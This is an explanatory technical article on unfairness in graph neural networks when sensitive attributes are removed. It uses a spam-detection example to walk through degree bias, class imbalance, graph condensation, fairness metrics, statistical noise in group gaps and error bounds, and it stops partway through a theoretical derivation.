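# Unfairness in graph neural networks without sensitive attributes: node degree, class imbalance and graph condensation

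## How graph neural networks predict, and why removing sensitive attributes is not enough

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of connected items, such as people in a social network or papers that cite each other. It predicts something about each item from that item's own data and the data of the items it connects to. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists credit-risk modelling, criminal justice and social analytics among the uses of GNNs. Bad predictions in these settings can harm people, so an obvious precaution is to delete sensitive attributes such as race, gender and age from the data before training. But a GNN can still make much worse predictions for some people or items than for others because of how they are connected, because some classes are rare, or because engineers shrank the graph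 before training on it.

### A social network as a graph

Suppose a social network wants to tell spam accounts from genuine ones. The network can be represented as a graph, in which each account is a node and each friendship is an edge. A node's degree is the number of edges it has, so an account with four friends has degree 4. Degrees vary widely within one graph. Pokec, a Slovak social network, is a common test case in fairness research. The survey *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists one regional extract of it with 66,569 users and 729,129 friendships. That is about 22 friends per user on average, though some may have only one and others hundreds.

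The platform also has features for every account, such as posts per day or the share of posts that contain links, and it wants to assign each account to one of two classes, "spam" or "genuine". Moderators have checked a small number of accounts by hand. These are the labelled nodes, whose true class is known and can be used for training.

Homophily is the tendency of connected nodes to share a class, as when genuine accounts mostly befriend other genuine accounts. Heterophily is the opposite tendency, and spam accounts may well show it, since a spammer gains little from befriending other spammers. A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as gender, race, age or region, that decisions should not depend on. Friendships can also be homophilous in a sensitive attribute. For example, people may mostly befriend others from their own region, whether or not spammers befriend each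 other.

### What one layer computes

A GNN builds its predictions in layers. In each layer every node updates its representation, the list of numbers that stands for it inside the model, from the representations of its neighbours. Researchers call this message passing. Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024), in *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, write a general layer as

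$$H^{(l)} = \sigma\left(H^{(l-1)}W_1 + P\,H^{(l-1)}W_2 + XW_3\right)$$

Each row of $X$ holds one account's features, and each row of $H^{(l)}$ holds one account's representation after layer $l$, with $H^{(0)} = X$. The matrices $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ contain the trained weights, which are separate for each layer and shared by all accounts. The function $\sigma$ is non-linear, and in the last layer it outputs class probabilities. Inside the brackets, the left-hand term carries forward an account's own representation, the middle term brings in its neighbours' representations, and the right-hand term adds the account's original features again.

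The matrix $P$ is the graph filter, which sets how much each neighbour counts. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever two accounts are friends and a 0 elsewhere, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of degrees. The averaging filter, $D^{-1}A$, gives every friend of account $i$ the weight $1/d_i$, where $d_i$ is the degree of $i$. Symmetric scaling, $D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, gives friend $j$ the weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, so the weight is smaller when either account has more friends. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, chose symmetric scaling for the graph convolutional network (GCN), which has become a standard GNN. They also added an edge from every node to itself, so that the sum includes the node's own features.

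In a simple example, Ana and Ben have genuine accounts, Ana with one friend and Ben with four. Each account has a single feature, which is around +1 for genuine accounts and around −1 for spam accounts. The calculation leaves out the weights, the non-linear function and Ana's and Ben's own features. Ben's friends are all genuine, and their values are 1.4, 0.6, −0.2 and 1.8. Ana's only friend is Ben's friend with the value −0.2. Each of the four friends has degree 4.

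| Account and filter | Weight on each friend | Incoming message | Message if every friend scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, averaging | 1 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Ben, averaging | 1/4 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Ana, symmetric scaling | 1/2 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Ben, symmetric scaling | 1/4 | 0.9 | 1 |

One odd friend among four barely changes Ben's message, but Ana's message comes entirely from that friend and falls on the spam side of zero. If genuine accounts' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 1, a single friend's score falls below zero about 16% of the time, and the average of four falls below zero about 2% of the time. Symmetric scaling doesn't change these probabilities here, because it halves both Ana's message and its standard deviation. But it does move her typical message to 0.5, closer to the class boundary than Ben's at 1.

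Subramonian and colleagues show mathematically that, in GNNs without non-linear functions, averaging gives low-degree nodes representations with a higher variance, and symmetric scaling gives them representations of smaller magnitude, roughly in proportion to the square root of the degree. With the self-connections that Kipf and Welling add, Ana's own features have a weight of 1/2 in her representation, and Ben's have a weight of 1/5 in his. A second layer repeats the operation on the updated representations, so Ana's representation then also reflects her friend's friends.

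### Learning from a few labels

Moderators cannot check every account, so the platform trains in a semi-supervised way: the model has the whole graph and every account's features, but only some of the labels. This is the setting Kipf and Welling made standard. Their training loss is the usual cross-entropy error, which penalises low probability on the true class, and it runs over the labelled nodes alone:

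$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{l \in \mathcal{Y}_L}\sum_{f} Y_{lf}\,\ln Z_{lf}$$

where $\mathcal{Y}_L$ is the set of labelled nodes, $Y_{lf}$ is 1 if node $l$ belongs to class $f$ and 0 otherwise, and $Z_{lf}$ is the probability that the model gives to that class.

The share of nodes with labels can be very small. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per class in three citation networks, where nodes are papers and edges are citations. That was 5.2% of the 2,708 papers in Cora, which has seven classes, and 0.3% of the 19,717 in Pubmed, which has three. On NELL, a graph of facts with 210 classes, they trained on one labelled example per class.

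Edges let a GNN learn from few labels. Older methods added a penalty whenever two connected nodes received different predictions, which assumes that neighbours share a class. Kipf and Welling pointed out that an edge need not mean similarity, so they dropped the penalty and gave the graph to the model directly. In a two-layer GNN, an unlabelled account affects training if it lies within two steps of a labelled one. An account further away doesn't affect the loss, but the model still classifies it, using weights fitted on other accounts' neighbourhoods.

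### How a deleted attribute comes back

Suppose the sensitive attribute is region, and the platform deletes that column. Say that 60% of users in the north and 40% of users in the south follow a football club. A guess at a user's region from this feature alone is right 60% of the time. If the user has 15 friends, all from the user's own region, a guess based on whether most of them follow the club is right about 79% of the time. Averaging over neighbours has much the same effect, so a user's region can be easier to guess from the account's representation than from any single feature left in the data.

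Lu and colleagues call this structural bias propagation. When connected people tend to share a sensitive attribute, repeated rounds of message passing build up information about that attribute in the representations. Their method flags edges that join two people of the same group and also touch a high-degree node or belong to a triangle of mutual connections. During message passing, it randomly drops some of these edges and weakens the others. It needs the sensitive attribute to find these edges during training, but not to make predictions. Deleting the attribute before training would therefore make the method unusable.

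### Degree, rare classes and condensed graphs

Some disparities do not need a sensitive attribute anywhere, not even a hidden one. The nodes could be research papers or products.

A node's degree affects its prediction through the filter, as it did for Ana and Ben, and also through the labels. If moderators have labelled 5% of accounts at random, an account with one friend has a 5% chance of having a labelled friend, one with four friends has about a 19% chance, and one with 22 friends has about a 68% chance. Subramonian and colleagues found that high-degree papers in the citation network CiteSeer generally had a lower test loss than low-degree papers under each of three filters. This pattern is common but not universal. They saw no clear advantage for high-degree nodes in chameleon and squirrel, two heterophilic Wikipedia networks, because extra neighbours of other classes do not help. Where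 the gap does appear, its causes take some work to separate.

Class imbalance, a large difference in the number of nodes or labelled nodes between classes, affects a model's predictions through the loss. If 20 of 1,000 accounts are spam, a model that calls every account genuine is right 98% of the time and finds no spam. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* that models tend to do well on groups with ample data and badly on groups with little, and that the smaller groups, such as fraudulent payments, are often the ones that matter most. In graphs, classes also differ in how they connect, which *GraphIFE* (2025) notes in the context of imbalanced node classification. A spam account with three genuine friends and one spam friend, at the typical scores of +1 and −1, receives an average of 0.5, which looks like a genuine account's message.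 Labelling 20 accounts from each class does not fully solve the problem, because the 20 labelled spammers may all be in one part of the network, far from most other spammers. Researchers call this uneven placement topology imbalance.

Training on a very large graph takes a lot of memory and time, so engineers may first use graph condensation to build a much smaller synthetic graph, then train the model on that. Unlike methods that keep a selection of the real nodes, condensation generates new features and connections, with the aim that a model trained on the small graph performs like one trained on the original (Gao, Huang and colleagues, *FairGC*, 2026). In the experiments of *GCARe* (2023), a study of fairness in condensation, 90 synthetic nodes replaced the citation graph Ogbn-arxiv, reducing it to 0.053% of its original size. A graph this small can preserve overall accuracy while losing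 much of what the model needs for a poorly connected group or a rare class. The synthetic nodes also carry no record of group membership, which rules out many of the standard methods for training a fair GNN afterwards.

### Structural groups and demographic groups

Low-degree accounts form a structural group, a set of nodes defined by position in the graph. Women, or users from one region, form a demographic group, defined by a sensitive attribute. A model may perform unequally across structural groups without disadvantaging any particular demographic group, but the literature often conflates claims of structural and demographic unfairness.

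The same degree gap can produce regional gaps of different sizes, or none. If a model is right for 70% of low-degree users and 90% of high-degree users, it has a degree gap of 20 points. If half the users in both the north and the south have a low degree, accuracy is 80% in both regions. If half the northern users but only a fifth of the southern users have a low degree, accuracy is 80% in the north and 86% in the south. The 20-point degree gap then produces a 6-point regional gap, whose size and direction depend entirely on how low-degree users are distributed between the regions. A regional gap can also exist without a degree gap, for instance when information about region leaks along the edges.

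An auditor also cannot assume that minorities have few connections. *Visibility of minorities in social networks* (Karimi, Génois and colleagues, 2017) simulated growing networks in which newcomers prefer to connect to popular members, with an adjustable preference for their own group or the other. When everyone preferred the other group, a minority of 20% received more than 40% of all connections. When people preferred their own group, the minority's share dropped below 20%, and it recovered only when the two groups separated completely. In a real network of sexual contacts, the smaller group, the buyers of sex, was over-represented among the highest-degree nodes, while in a physics citation network, papers on the smaller of two topics were heavily under-represented among them.

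Group size also matters. In the simulations of *Stronger together?* (2024), a stronger preference for its own members helped a 30% minority but harmed a 20% one, measured by average degree, with the turning point near 25% in large networks. Luo and colleagues found that in Credit, a graph of credit-card users, the larger age group outnumbers the smaller by about 10 to 1 overall but by only 2.25 to 1 among high-degree users. In the Pokec extract with region as the attribute, the ratio instead rises from 2.12 overall to 2.51 among high-degree users. A degree gap of the same size would therefore affect demographic groups differently in the two graphs.

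Luo and colleagues define structural fairness separately from fairness between demographic groups, but their discussion of condensation mixes the two. They suggest that condensed graphs may under-represent "minority or under-connected nodes", but their comparison measures only gaps between demographic groups, so it does not test the claim about under-connected nodes. *GCARe* distinguishes the two more carefully. It splits the papers in Cora into three groups by degree and the users in Credit into two groups by age, and reports a different measure for each. Subramonian and colleagues, who focus on degree, warn that reducing a degree gap does not necessarily make a model fair to protected social groups.

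Some claims are also easier to check than others. An auditor needs the graph, the predictions and some true labels to check whether low-degree accounts fare worse. Checking whether women or northern users fare worse also requires knowing who belongs to those groups, at least for a sample. Many organisations lack this information because privacy rules can make sensitive attributes unavailable, as *Grad2Fair* (2026) notes, and users are often reluctant to disclose them.

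## Choosing the groups and the measures

An audit of the spam model starts with two choices: which accounts to compare, and which number to compare them by. Either choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose the test set has 1,000 accounts and the model does better on accounts with more friends:

| Number of friends | Accounts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 60% |
| 2 to 4 | 300 | 75% |
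| 5 to 9 | 300 | 88% |
| 10 or more | 200 | 90% |

For the same predictions, the gap depends on how the auditor groups the accounts. Accounts with ten or more friends are 30 points ahead of accounts with one friend. The gap is about 20 points if the auditor splits the accounts into halves at five friends, and about 14 points if the auditor counts everyone with fewer than ten friends as low-degree.

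### Forming degree groups

One approach is to set the thresholds so that the groups have similar sizes. *GCARe* did this for the 1,000 test papers in Cora, with three groups of 400, 348 and 252, and for Ogbn-arxiv, with five groups of between 7,029 and 11,576. This includes every test node and leaves no group tiny, but it can put nodes with very different accuracy into one group. In the example above, the lower half has an accuracy of 69%, while accounts with a single friend have an accuracy of 60%.

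*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of twelve methods, compares the 20% of test nodes with the highest degree to the 20% with the lowest. The gap is signed, so a positive number means that high-degree nodes do better. This contrasts the extremes sharply but leaves out the middle 60%. If the model did worst on accounts with a moderate number of friends, the gap could still be zero. Ties are also a problem, because if 35% of accounts have exactly one friend, the lowest fifth is an arbitrary selection of them. The cutoffs also depend on the graph. Cora has about 4 connections per paper and WikiCS, a graph of linked Wikipedia articles, has about 37 per article, so "low-degree" can mean quite different numbers of connections in the two.

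Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *RAWLSGCN*, point out that a threshold set too high brings well-predicted nodes into the low-degree group and raises that group's average. A model can then look balanced while the nodes with the fewest connections still get poor predictions. They avoid thresholds by making a separate group for every degree that occurs in the graph. Some of these groups are very small, however, and the paper's plot of accuracy by degree leaves out groups of five nodes or fewer.

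Degree can also be too narrow a measure, because it counts only direct neighbours. An account may have a single friend who has 300 other friends, and a two-layer GNN draws on all of them. *Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning with Learnable Structural Augmentation* (2025) therefore groups nodes by a generalised degree, which covers the neighbourhood within a chosen number of steps.

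None of these methods is right for every graph. It helps to plot accuracy against degree and then choose the groups before comparing any models. Otherwise an auditor can end up choosing the grouping that makes a repair look best.

### Measures for degree groups

Let $a_k$ be the accuracy in group $k$, the share of its test nodes that the model classifies correctly. With $K$ groups and $\bar a$ as the mean of their accuracies, the three most useful summaries are

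$$\Delta_{acc} = \max_k a_k - \min_k a_k, \qquad \sigma_{acc} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(a_k-\bar a)^2}, \qquad a_{worst} = \min_k a_k$$

Δacc is the gap between the highest and lowest group accuracy, σacc is the standard deviation of the group accuracies, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of them. If a model correctly classifies 70% of 800 low-degree accounts and 90% of 200 high-degree accounts, it gets 740 of the 1,000 right, an overall accuracy of 74%. Δacc is 20 points, σacc is 10 points and worst-group accuracy is 70%. If the group sizes were reversed, overall accuracy would be 86% with the same gap. Overall accuracy mostly reflects the larger group, so it can't reveal a degree gap.

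With only two groups, σacc is always half of Δacc. With more groups, the ratio can vary, because Δacc depends only on the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy, while σacc depends on all of them.

Kang and colleagues instead average the cross-entropy loss over the nodes of each degree and measure the variance of those averages. They chose the loss because training requires a smooth function, and accuracy isn't smooth. But the loss can fall while the predictions stay wrong. If the model raises the probability of a spam account's true class from 0.30 to 0.45, the loss on that account falls from 1.20 to 0.80, and the model still classifies it as genuine.

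### Measures for classes

With class imbalance, the groups are the classes themselves. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Imbalanced Learning on Graphs*, describe the degree of imbalance by the imbalance ratio, the number of labelled nodes in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest. That describes the data. To describe the model's performance, an auditor counts three things for each class $c$: the nodes that the model correctly assigns to it ($TP_c$), the nodes of that class that the model misses ($FN_c$), and the nodes of other classes that it wrongly assigns to it ($FP_c$). Then, with $C$ classes,

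$$\text{recall}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c+FN_c}, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \text{recall}_c$$

$$F1_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c+FP_c+FN_c}, \qquad \text{macro-}F1 = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c F1_c$$

Recall is the share of a class's nodes that the model classifies correctly. F1 also falls when the model wrongly assigns nodes from other classes to it. Averaging either measure over the classes gives every class the same weight, whatever its size.

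Suppose 900 test accounts are genuine and 100 are spam, and the model classifies all of them as genuine. Its accuracy is 90%. Recall is 100% for genuine accounts and 0% for spam, so balanced accuracy is 50%. F1 is about 0.95 for genuine accounts and 0 for spam, so macro-F1 is about 0.47.

Suppose another model catches 80 of the 100 spammers but also flags 180 genuine accounts. Its accuracy is only 80%, lower than that of the useless model, but its balanced accuracy is also 80%. Its macro-F1 is about 0.66, since fewer than a third of the accounts it flags are spam. Reporting macro-F1 next to balanced accuracy therefore makes sense when false alarms matter. The recall of each class is also worth reporting separately, because an average over several rare classes can hide one that the model never finds.

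### Measures for groups of people

The standard measures for demographic groups compare predictions for a positive class, written as 1. For a sensitive attribute $s$ with two values, a true class $y$ and a predicted class $\hat y$,

$$\Delta_{SP} = \left|P(\hat y=1\mid s=0)-P(\hat y=1\mid s=1)\right|$$

$$\Delta_{EO} = \left|t_0-t_1\right|, \qquad t_g = P(\hat y=1\mid s=g,\ y=1)$$

where $t_g$ is the share of group $g$'s true positives, the people whose true class is 1, to whom the model gives the positive prediction.

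The statistical parity difference, ΔSP, compares how often the model gives each group the positive prediction. The equal opportunity difference, ΔEO, makes the same comparison only among people who truly belong to the positive class. If spam is the positive class, ΔEO compares the share of spammers the model catches in each region. It would not change if the model wrongly flagged far more genuine users in one region, so an auditor who cares about those users should make "genuine" the positive class.

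Both measures can also be low because a model predicts poorly. For example, a model that calls everyone genuine scores zero on both. Guo and colleagues tested eight methods on Tolokers, a graph of crowdsourcing workers, by predicting which users the platform had banned and comparing users with and without higher education. The method with the smallest ΔSP and ΔEO, at 1.1 and 1.9 points, was also the worst at ranking banned users above the rest.

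Some researchers apply the same two measures to degree groups. *Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning with Learnable Structural Augmentation* computes the difference for each class and averages over the classes. ΔSP seems a poor choice for degree groups. If 30% of low-degree accounts and 10% of high-degree accounts really are spam, a model that makes no mistakes has a ΔSP of 20 points. The same model has a ΔEO of zero.

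The same measures are enough to audit graph condensation. The auditor trains one model on the original graph and another on the condensed graph, tests both on the same real nodes, and compares them using whichever measure fits the groups.

### What would count as fair

The measures reflect different ideas of fairness. The simplest is equal accuracy. *Fairness in Graph Mining* (2022) defines degree-related fairness as nodes getting similar utility, for example similar accuracy, whatever their degree. Δacc and σacc measure how far a model is from equal accuracy.

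Another idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls. His difference principle allows inequality only where it benefits the worst-off group, so the aim is to make the worst-off as well off as possible. For a classifier, the closest measure is worst-group accuracy. Kang and colleagues cite Rawls but minimise the variance between groups, on the grounds that the principle reaches a stable state when no group is worse off than the others. The two aims can pull apart, as these three models for the same 1,000 accounts show:

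| Model | 800 low-degree accounts | 200 high-degree accounts | Overall | Δacc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 90% | 74% | 20 points |
| Repair A | 68% | 70% | 68.4% | 2 points |
| Repair B | 75% | 97% | 79.4% | 22 points |

Repair A scores very well on Δacc, although it makes predictions worse for both groups. Repair B improves predictions for both groups but widens the gap, and it is clearly the best by Rawls's principle. Equal accuracy has some value of its own, for instance when high-degree and low-degree users compete for the same loans or jobs. It is harder to see whom repair A would benefit in spam detection. At a minimum, anyone who reports a smaller gap should also report each group's accuracy before and after the repair.

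The third idea, individual fairness, has no groups. It requires similar treatment of similar individuals. *Bridging the Fairness Divide* (2024) expresses this as a Lipschitz condition, which limits how far two outputs can differ given how far the inputs differ:

$$\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_j)\rVert \le L\,\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's output for person $i$ and $L$ is a constant. The difficulty is in deciding who is similar. Suppose Ana and Ben post the same things equally often. If similarity depends only on their own features, they should get nearly the same prediction, and a GNN that gives Ana a much higher spam score because of her one odd friend is unfair to her. If similarity includes their friends, the different scores may be acceptable. The condition also has nothing to do with being right, since a model that calls everyone genuine satisfies it perfectly.

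### Unfair gaps and harder cases

A gap between groups may reflect a flaw in the model or a real difference in difficulty. Suppose Ana has one friend and Ben has four, friends always share a class, the two classes are equally common, and spam accounts' scores are spread around −1 as a mirror image of the genuine ones. The best cut-off is then zero. A model that sees only friends' scores could be right at most about 84% of the time on accounts like Ana's and 98% on accounts like Ben's, because one friend's score points to the wrong class more often than four friends' scores combined. Closing this 14-point gap would require more information about Ana or worse predictions for Ben.

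No model can do better than one that outputs the true probability of the outcome given its inputs. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even this model will usually have different accuracy and error rates in each group if the data differ between groups. Equal performance is therefore an unreliable test of fairness.

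Another check is calibration, which means that the model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If the best possible model can use group membership, it is calibrated in every group, even when its accuracy differs between groups. Suppose a model is right for 70% of low-degree accounts. If its average confidence on them is also 70%, the low accuracy may just reflect hard cases. If its average confidence is 90%, it is overconfident, and users or moderators may trust predictions that they shouldn't. *GETS* (2024) compares calibration errors across degree groups and aims to make them similar. Good calibration doesn't prove that a model is as accurate as it could be, though. A model that gives every low-degree account the average spam rate for that group is calibrated, but it can't separate spam accounts from legitimate ones within the group.

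An auditor can also compare the groups on the same mix of cases. Suppose the model is right for 95% of accounts with full profiles and 60% of accounts with nearly empty ones, regardless of degree. If 80% of low-degree accounts but only 20% of high-degree accounts have nearly empty profiles, accuracy is 67% for low-degree accounts and 88% for high-degree ones. If the auditor weights each group so that half its accounts have full profiles and half have nearly empty ones, accuracy is 77.5% in both, so the profiles account for the whole gap. This works only if the auditor adjusts for the right variable. Adjusting for the number of neighbours' messages a node receives would remove almost any degree gap, because that number is the node's degree.

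Low recall on a rare class often results from a choice about how to weigh missed cases against false alarms. If 30 of 100 similar-looking accounts are spam, the most accurate policy is to call all 100 genuine, which finds no spammers. Flagging all 100 would catch the 30 spammers but wrongly flag 70 genuine users. The accounts are equally hard to tell apart under both policies, and which policy is better depends on what happens to wrongly flagged users and to the spammers' targets.

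Pfohl and colleagues also stress that fairness depends on what people do with the predictions. Even an unavoidable gap in accuracy can lead to unfair treatment if the platform suspends accounts automatically and makes more mistakes on low-degree users. The platform could ask moderators to review uncertain cases instead. A degree gap in a citation network such as Cora is mainly a technical weakness unless someone uses the predictions in a way that affects the papers' authors.

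The test data may be misleading. Moderators may mostly check accounts that other users report, and well-connected spammers probably attract more reports than isolated ones. Whether an account gets a label then depends on both its class and its degree. Pfohl and colleagues show that in such cases even a model that is optimal on the labelled data may be unreliable for the whole population, and an auditor can't detect the problem from the labelled data alone.

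### Gaps that arise by chance

Even a large gap may be noise if a group is small. To see how much noise to expect, score each prediction 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true accuracy is $p$, one score has a variance of $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. The average of $n$ independent scores has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. For two separate groups the variances add up, so the standard error of the gap is

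$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

If accuracy is 70% on 800 accounts and 90% on another 200, the 20-point gap has a standard error of 2.7 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 25 points. With only 80 and 20 accounts at the same accuracies, the interval is about 3 to 37 points. The standard error formula may understate the noise in a graph, because nodes with the same neighbours can receive the same misleading message and be misclassified together.

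Δacc needs extra caution because it is always calculated from the most extreme groups. If a model had a true accuracy of 80% in all three of *GCARe*'s Cora groups, chance alone would produce an average Δacc of nearly 4 points. With a true accuracy of 70% in all five of the much larger Ogbn-arxiv groups, the average Δacc would be about 1 point.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in every common summary of group differences that they tested, including the maximum gap and the variance. The bias tends to grow as the groups get smaller, so a split into many small groups can look less fair than a split into a few large ones when the true differences are identical. In one of their simulations, 100 groups of 50 people all had a true accuracy of 80%. Sampling noise gives such groups a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. For the variance,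 they recommend subtracting the average noise:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (a_k-\bar a)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{n_k}$$

and treating a negative result as zero.

Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data, does not solve this on its own because resampling adds a second round of noise. In the simulation with equal groups, none of the 1,000 bootstrap intervals contained the true variance of zero, with or without the correction above. When Lum and colleagues subtracted the noise from both rounds, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero. They warn that an exaggerated gap can lead engineers to change a model that didn't need fixing and make it worse for every group.

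Leaving out small groups would avoid noisy estimates but could hide the people who fare worst. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) replaces the separate calculation for each group with a regression model, which can give reliable estimates for groups of fewer than 25.

Training also adds chance variation, because a GNN starts from random weights that depend on the random seed. Guo and colleagues trained each method with five seeds. On Cora, the average degree gap was 5.7 points for GAT, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, with a standard deviation of 1.0 between seeds. For BGRL, which first learns from unlabelled graphs, the average gap was 8.3 points, with a standard deviation of 3.1. If the results follow bell curves, a single run of each would put the two methods in the wrong order about one time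 in five.

Running more random seeds doesn't remove the noise from small test groups. Guo and colleagues varied only the starting weights between seeds and kept the same labelled and test nodes. To find out whether a gap would also appear with other accounts, an auditor has to redraw the training and test nodes and repeat the comparison.

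## Testing for a degree gap and finding its cause

An auditor who finds a degree gap too large to be noise still has to identify its cause, because different causes need different repairs. An account with one friend may get poor predictions because a single friend gives the model little information, because no labelled account is nearby, because the graph filter shrinks its representation, or because its own profile is nearly empty. Researchers have offered many explanations since 2020 but have tested few of them rigorously.

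### Early measurements

Tang, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating and Mitigating Degree-Related Biases in Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained GCNs on the citation networks Cora, CiteSeer and Pubmed and on a graph from the discussion site Reddit, then plotted the error rate against node degree. Most nodes in each graph had a low degree, and among these nodes the error rate fell sharply as the degree rose, so the GCNs did worst on the most common kind of node.

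They also counted how many nodes of each degree had at least one labelled neighbour, and found that high-degree nodes were much more likely to have one. They took this as an explanation of the gap. Training reduces the error on labelled nodes, and a labelled node's prediction depends on messages from its neighbours, so nodes next to labelled ones take part in training more often and the model should fit them better.

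Nodes with more neighbours are also more likely to have a labelled neighbour, so a plot of accuracy against degree cannot separate the two effects. In Pubmed, labelled neighbours can explain only a little. The usual training set has 60 labelled papers out of 19,717, so if they are scattered at random, about 7% of papers with 25 connections have a labelled neighbour. If a model were right about 75% of these papers without a labelled neighbour, and having one guaranteed a correct answer, accuracy at degree 25 would rise by less than 2 points. Labelled papers two steps away may also help, but a large gap would need some other cause.

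Tang and colleagues backed up their measurements with a theorem about influence. For a GCN with $L$ layers, they defined

$$I(i,k)=\left\lVert \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_i^{(L)}}{\partial x_k}\right]\right\rVert, \qquad S(i)=\sum_{k\in\mathcal{Y}_L} I(i,k)$$

where $x_k$ holds the features of node $k$, $x_i^{(L)}$ is the final representation of node $i$, and the sum runs over the labelled nodes. $I(i,k)$ measures how strongly a small change in one node's features affects the other node's representation. With symmetric scaling, it doesn't matter on average which of the two nodes changes, because the filter gives the same weight to a message in either direction. $S(i)$ can therefore stand for node $i$'s total influence on the predictions that the loss depends on.

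According to the theorem, a node with a higher degree has a higher $S(i)$ in an untrained GCN. Symmetric scaling divides each message to node $i$ by $\sqrt{d_i}$, but the node receives $d_i$ messages, so the total grows in proportion to $d_i/\sqrt{d_i}=\sqrt{d_i}$. A node with 25 connections should have about five times the influence of a node with one.

The proof treats every neighbour's contribution as the same constant, so it in effect assumes that high-degree and low-degree nodes have similar neighbours. The theorem can therefore hold only on average. In a two-layer GCN, for example, a node three steps from the nearest labelled node has no influence on the loss, even if it has hundreds of connections. The theorem also covers only the network before training, and it doesn't establish that a node with more influence gets a better prediction. The theorem and measurements mainly motivated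 a repair method, SL-DSGCN, which partly tailors the weights to each degree and adds predicted labels.

### Conflicting explanations

Subramonian and colleagues surveyed 38 papers on the degree gap that cite this work. They found eleven explanations. These were the five most common:

| Proposed cause of the gap | Papers |
|---|---|
| The neighbourhoods of low-degree nodes contain too little information, or too much noise | 21 |
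| High-degree nodes dominate message passing and so influence training more | 7 |
| High-degree nodes increasingly affect other nodes' representations as a GNN gets more layers | 5 |
| Randomly placed labels are more likely to be near high-degree nodes | 3 |
| Representations of high-degree nodes cluster more tightly around the centre of their class, or are easier to separate | 3 |

Some papers proposed several causes, and some of the proposals conflict. If high-degree nodes form tighter clusters, their representations should vary less, but one surveyed paper attributed the gap to their varying more. Some papers traced the problem to training, and others to how a trained model handles new nodes. Only three of the 38 papers derived mathematically how a node's degree relates to its training and test error. The survey may have missed some papers, but the disagreement still matters because a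 fix aimed at training won't solve a problem that arises afterwards.

### A limit on the error rate

To connect the explanations, Subramonian and colleagues started from a simple question: how likely is a model to prefer a wrong class to the right one? Take a node whose true class is $c$ and some other class $c'$. The model gives each class a score, and the margin $m$ is the score for $c$ minus the score for $c'$. The model prefers the wrong class whenever $m$ is negative. The analysis treats the graph, the true classes and the weights as fixed, and each node's features as a random draw from a distribution that depends on its class. The margin therefore has an average and a variance, which give

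$$R=\frac{(\mathbb{E}[m])^2}{\mathrm{Var}[m]}, \qquad P(m<0)\le\frac{1}{1+R}$$

as long as the average margin is positive, meaning that the model gets the node right on average. The inequality is Cantelli's, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's inequality. $R$ is large when the margin is typically far above zero and doesn't vary much.

In the spam example, Ana has one friend and Ben has four, and each friend's score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. With the averaging filter, Ana's message has the same mean and standard deviation as her friend's score, so her $R$ is 1 and her probability of an error is at most 50%. Ben's message has a standard deviation of 0.5, so his $R$ is 4 and his probability of an error is at most 20%. These limits are much higher than the 16% and 2% error rates for bell-curve scores because the inequality holds for every distribution with the same mean and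 variance.

The inequality applies equally to a model that ignores edges. Degree enters the analysis only when we consider the structure of a GNN.

### Varied neighbours and helpful neighbours

For the next step, Subramonian and colleagues removed the non-linear functions between layers, a common simplification, and described message passing with random walks. A walk starts at the node and moves to a randomly chosen neighbour at each step. For a GNN with $L$ layers and the averaging filter, they proved that

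$$R\ge\frac{\left(\sum_{l=0}^{L}\beta_l\right)^2}{M(L+1)\sum_{l=0}^{L}\alpha_l}$$

$\alpha_l$ is the collision probability, the chance that two separate walks of $l$ steps end at the same node. It is low when the walks can reach many nodes, so the inverse collision probability, $1/\sum_l\alpha_l$, measures how varied the neighbourhood is. The prediction homogeneity, $\beta_l$, is the average score the model gives nodes at the end of an $l$-step walk. The score measures support for the wrong class over the right one, so a strongly negative $\beta_l$ means that the neighbourhood supports the right class. $M$ is an upper limit on the variance of any node's score.

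With one layer the formula is short. A walk of zero steps always ends where it started, so $\alpha_0=1$. Two walks of one step choose the same neighbour with probability $1/d$, where $d$ is the degree. Writing $\beta$ for $\beta_0+\beta_1$,

$$R\ge\frac{\beta^2}{2M(1+1/d)}$$

If $\beta^2/M$ is 8 for every node, the limits are:

| Degree | $R$ is at least | Probability of preferring the wrong class is at most |
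|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 0.24 |
| 25 | 3.85 | 0.21 |

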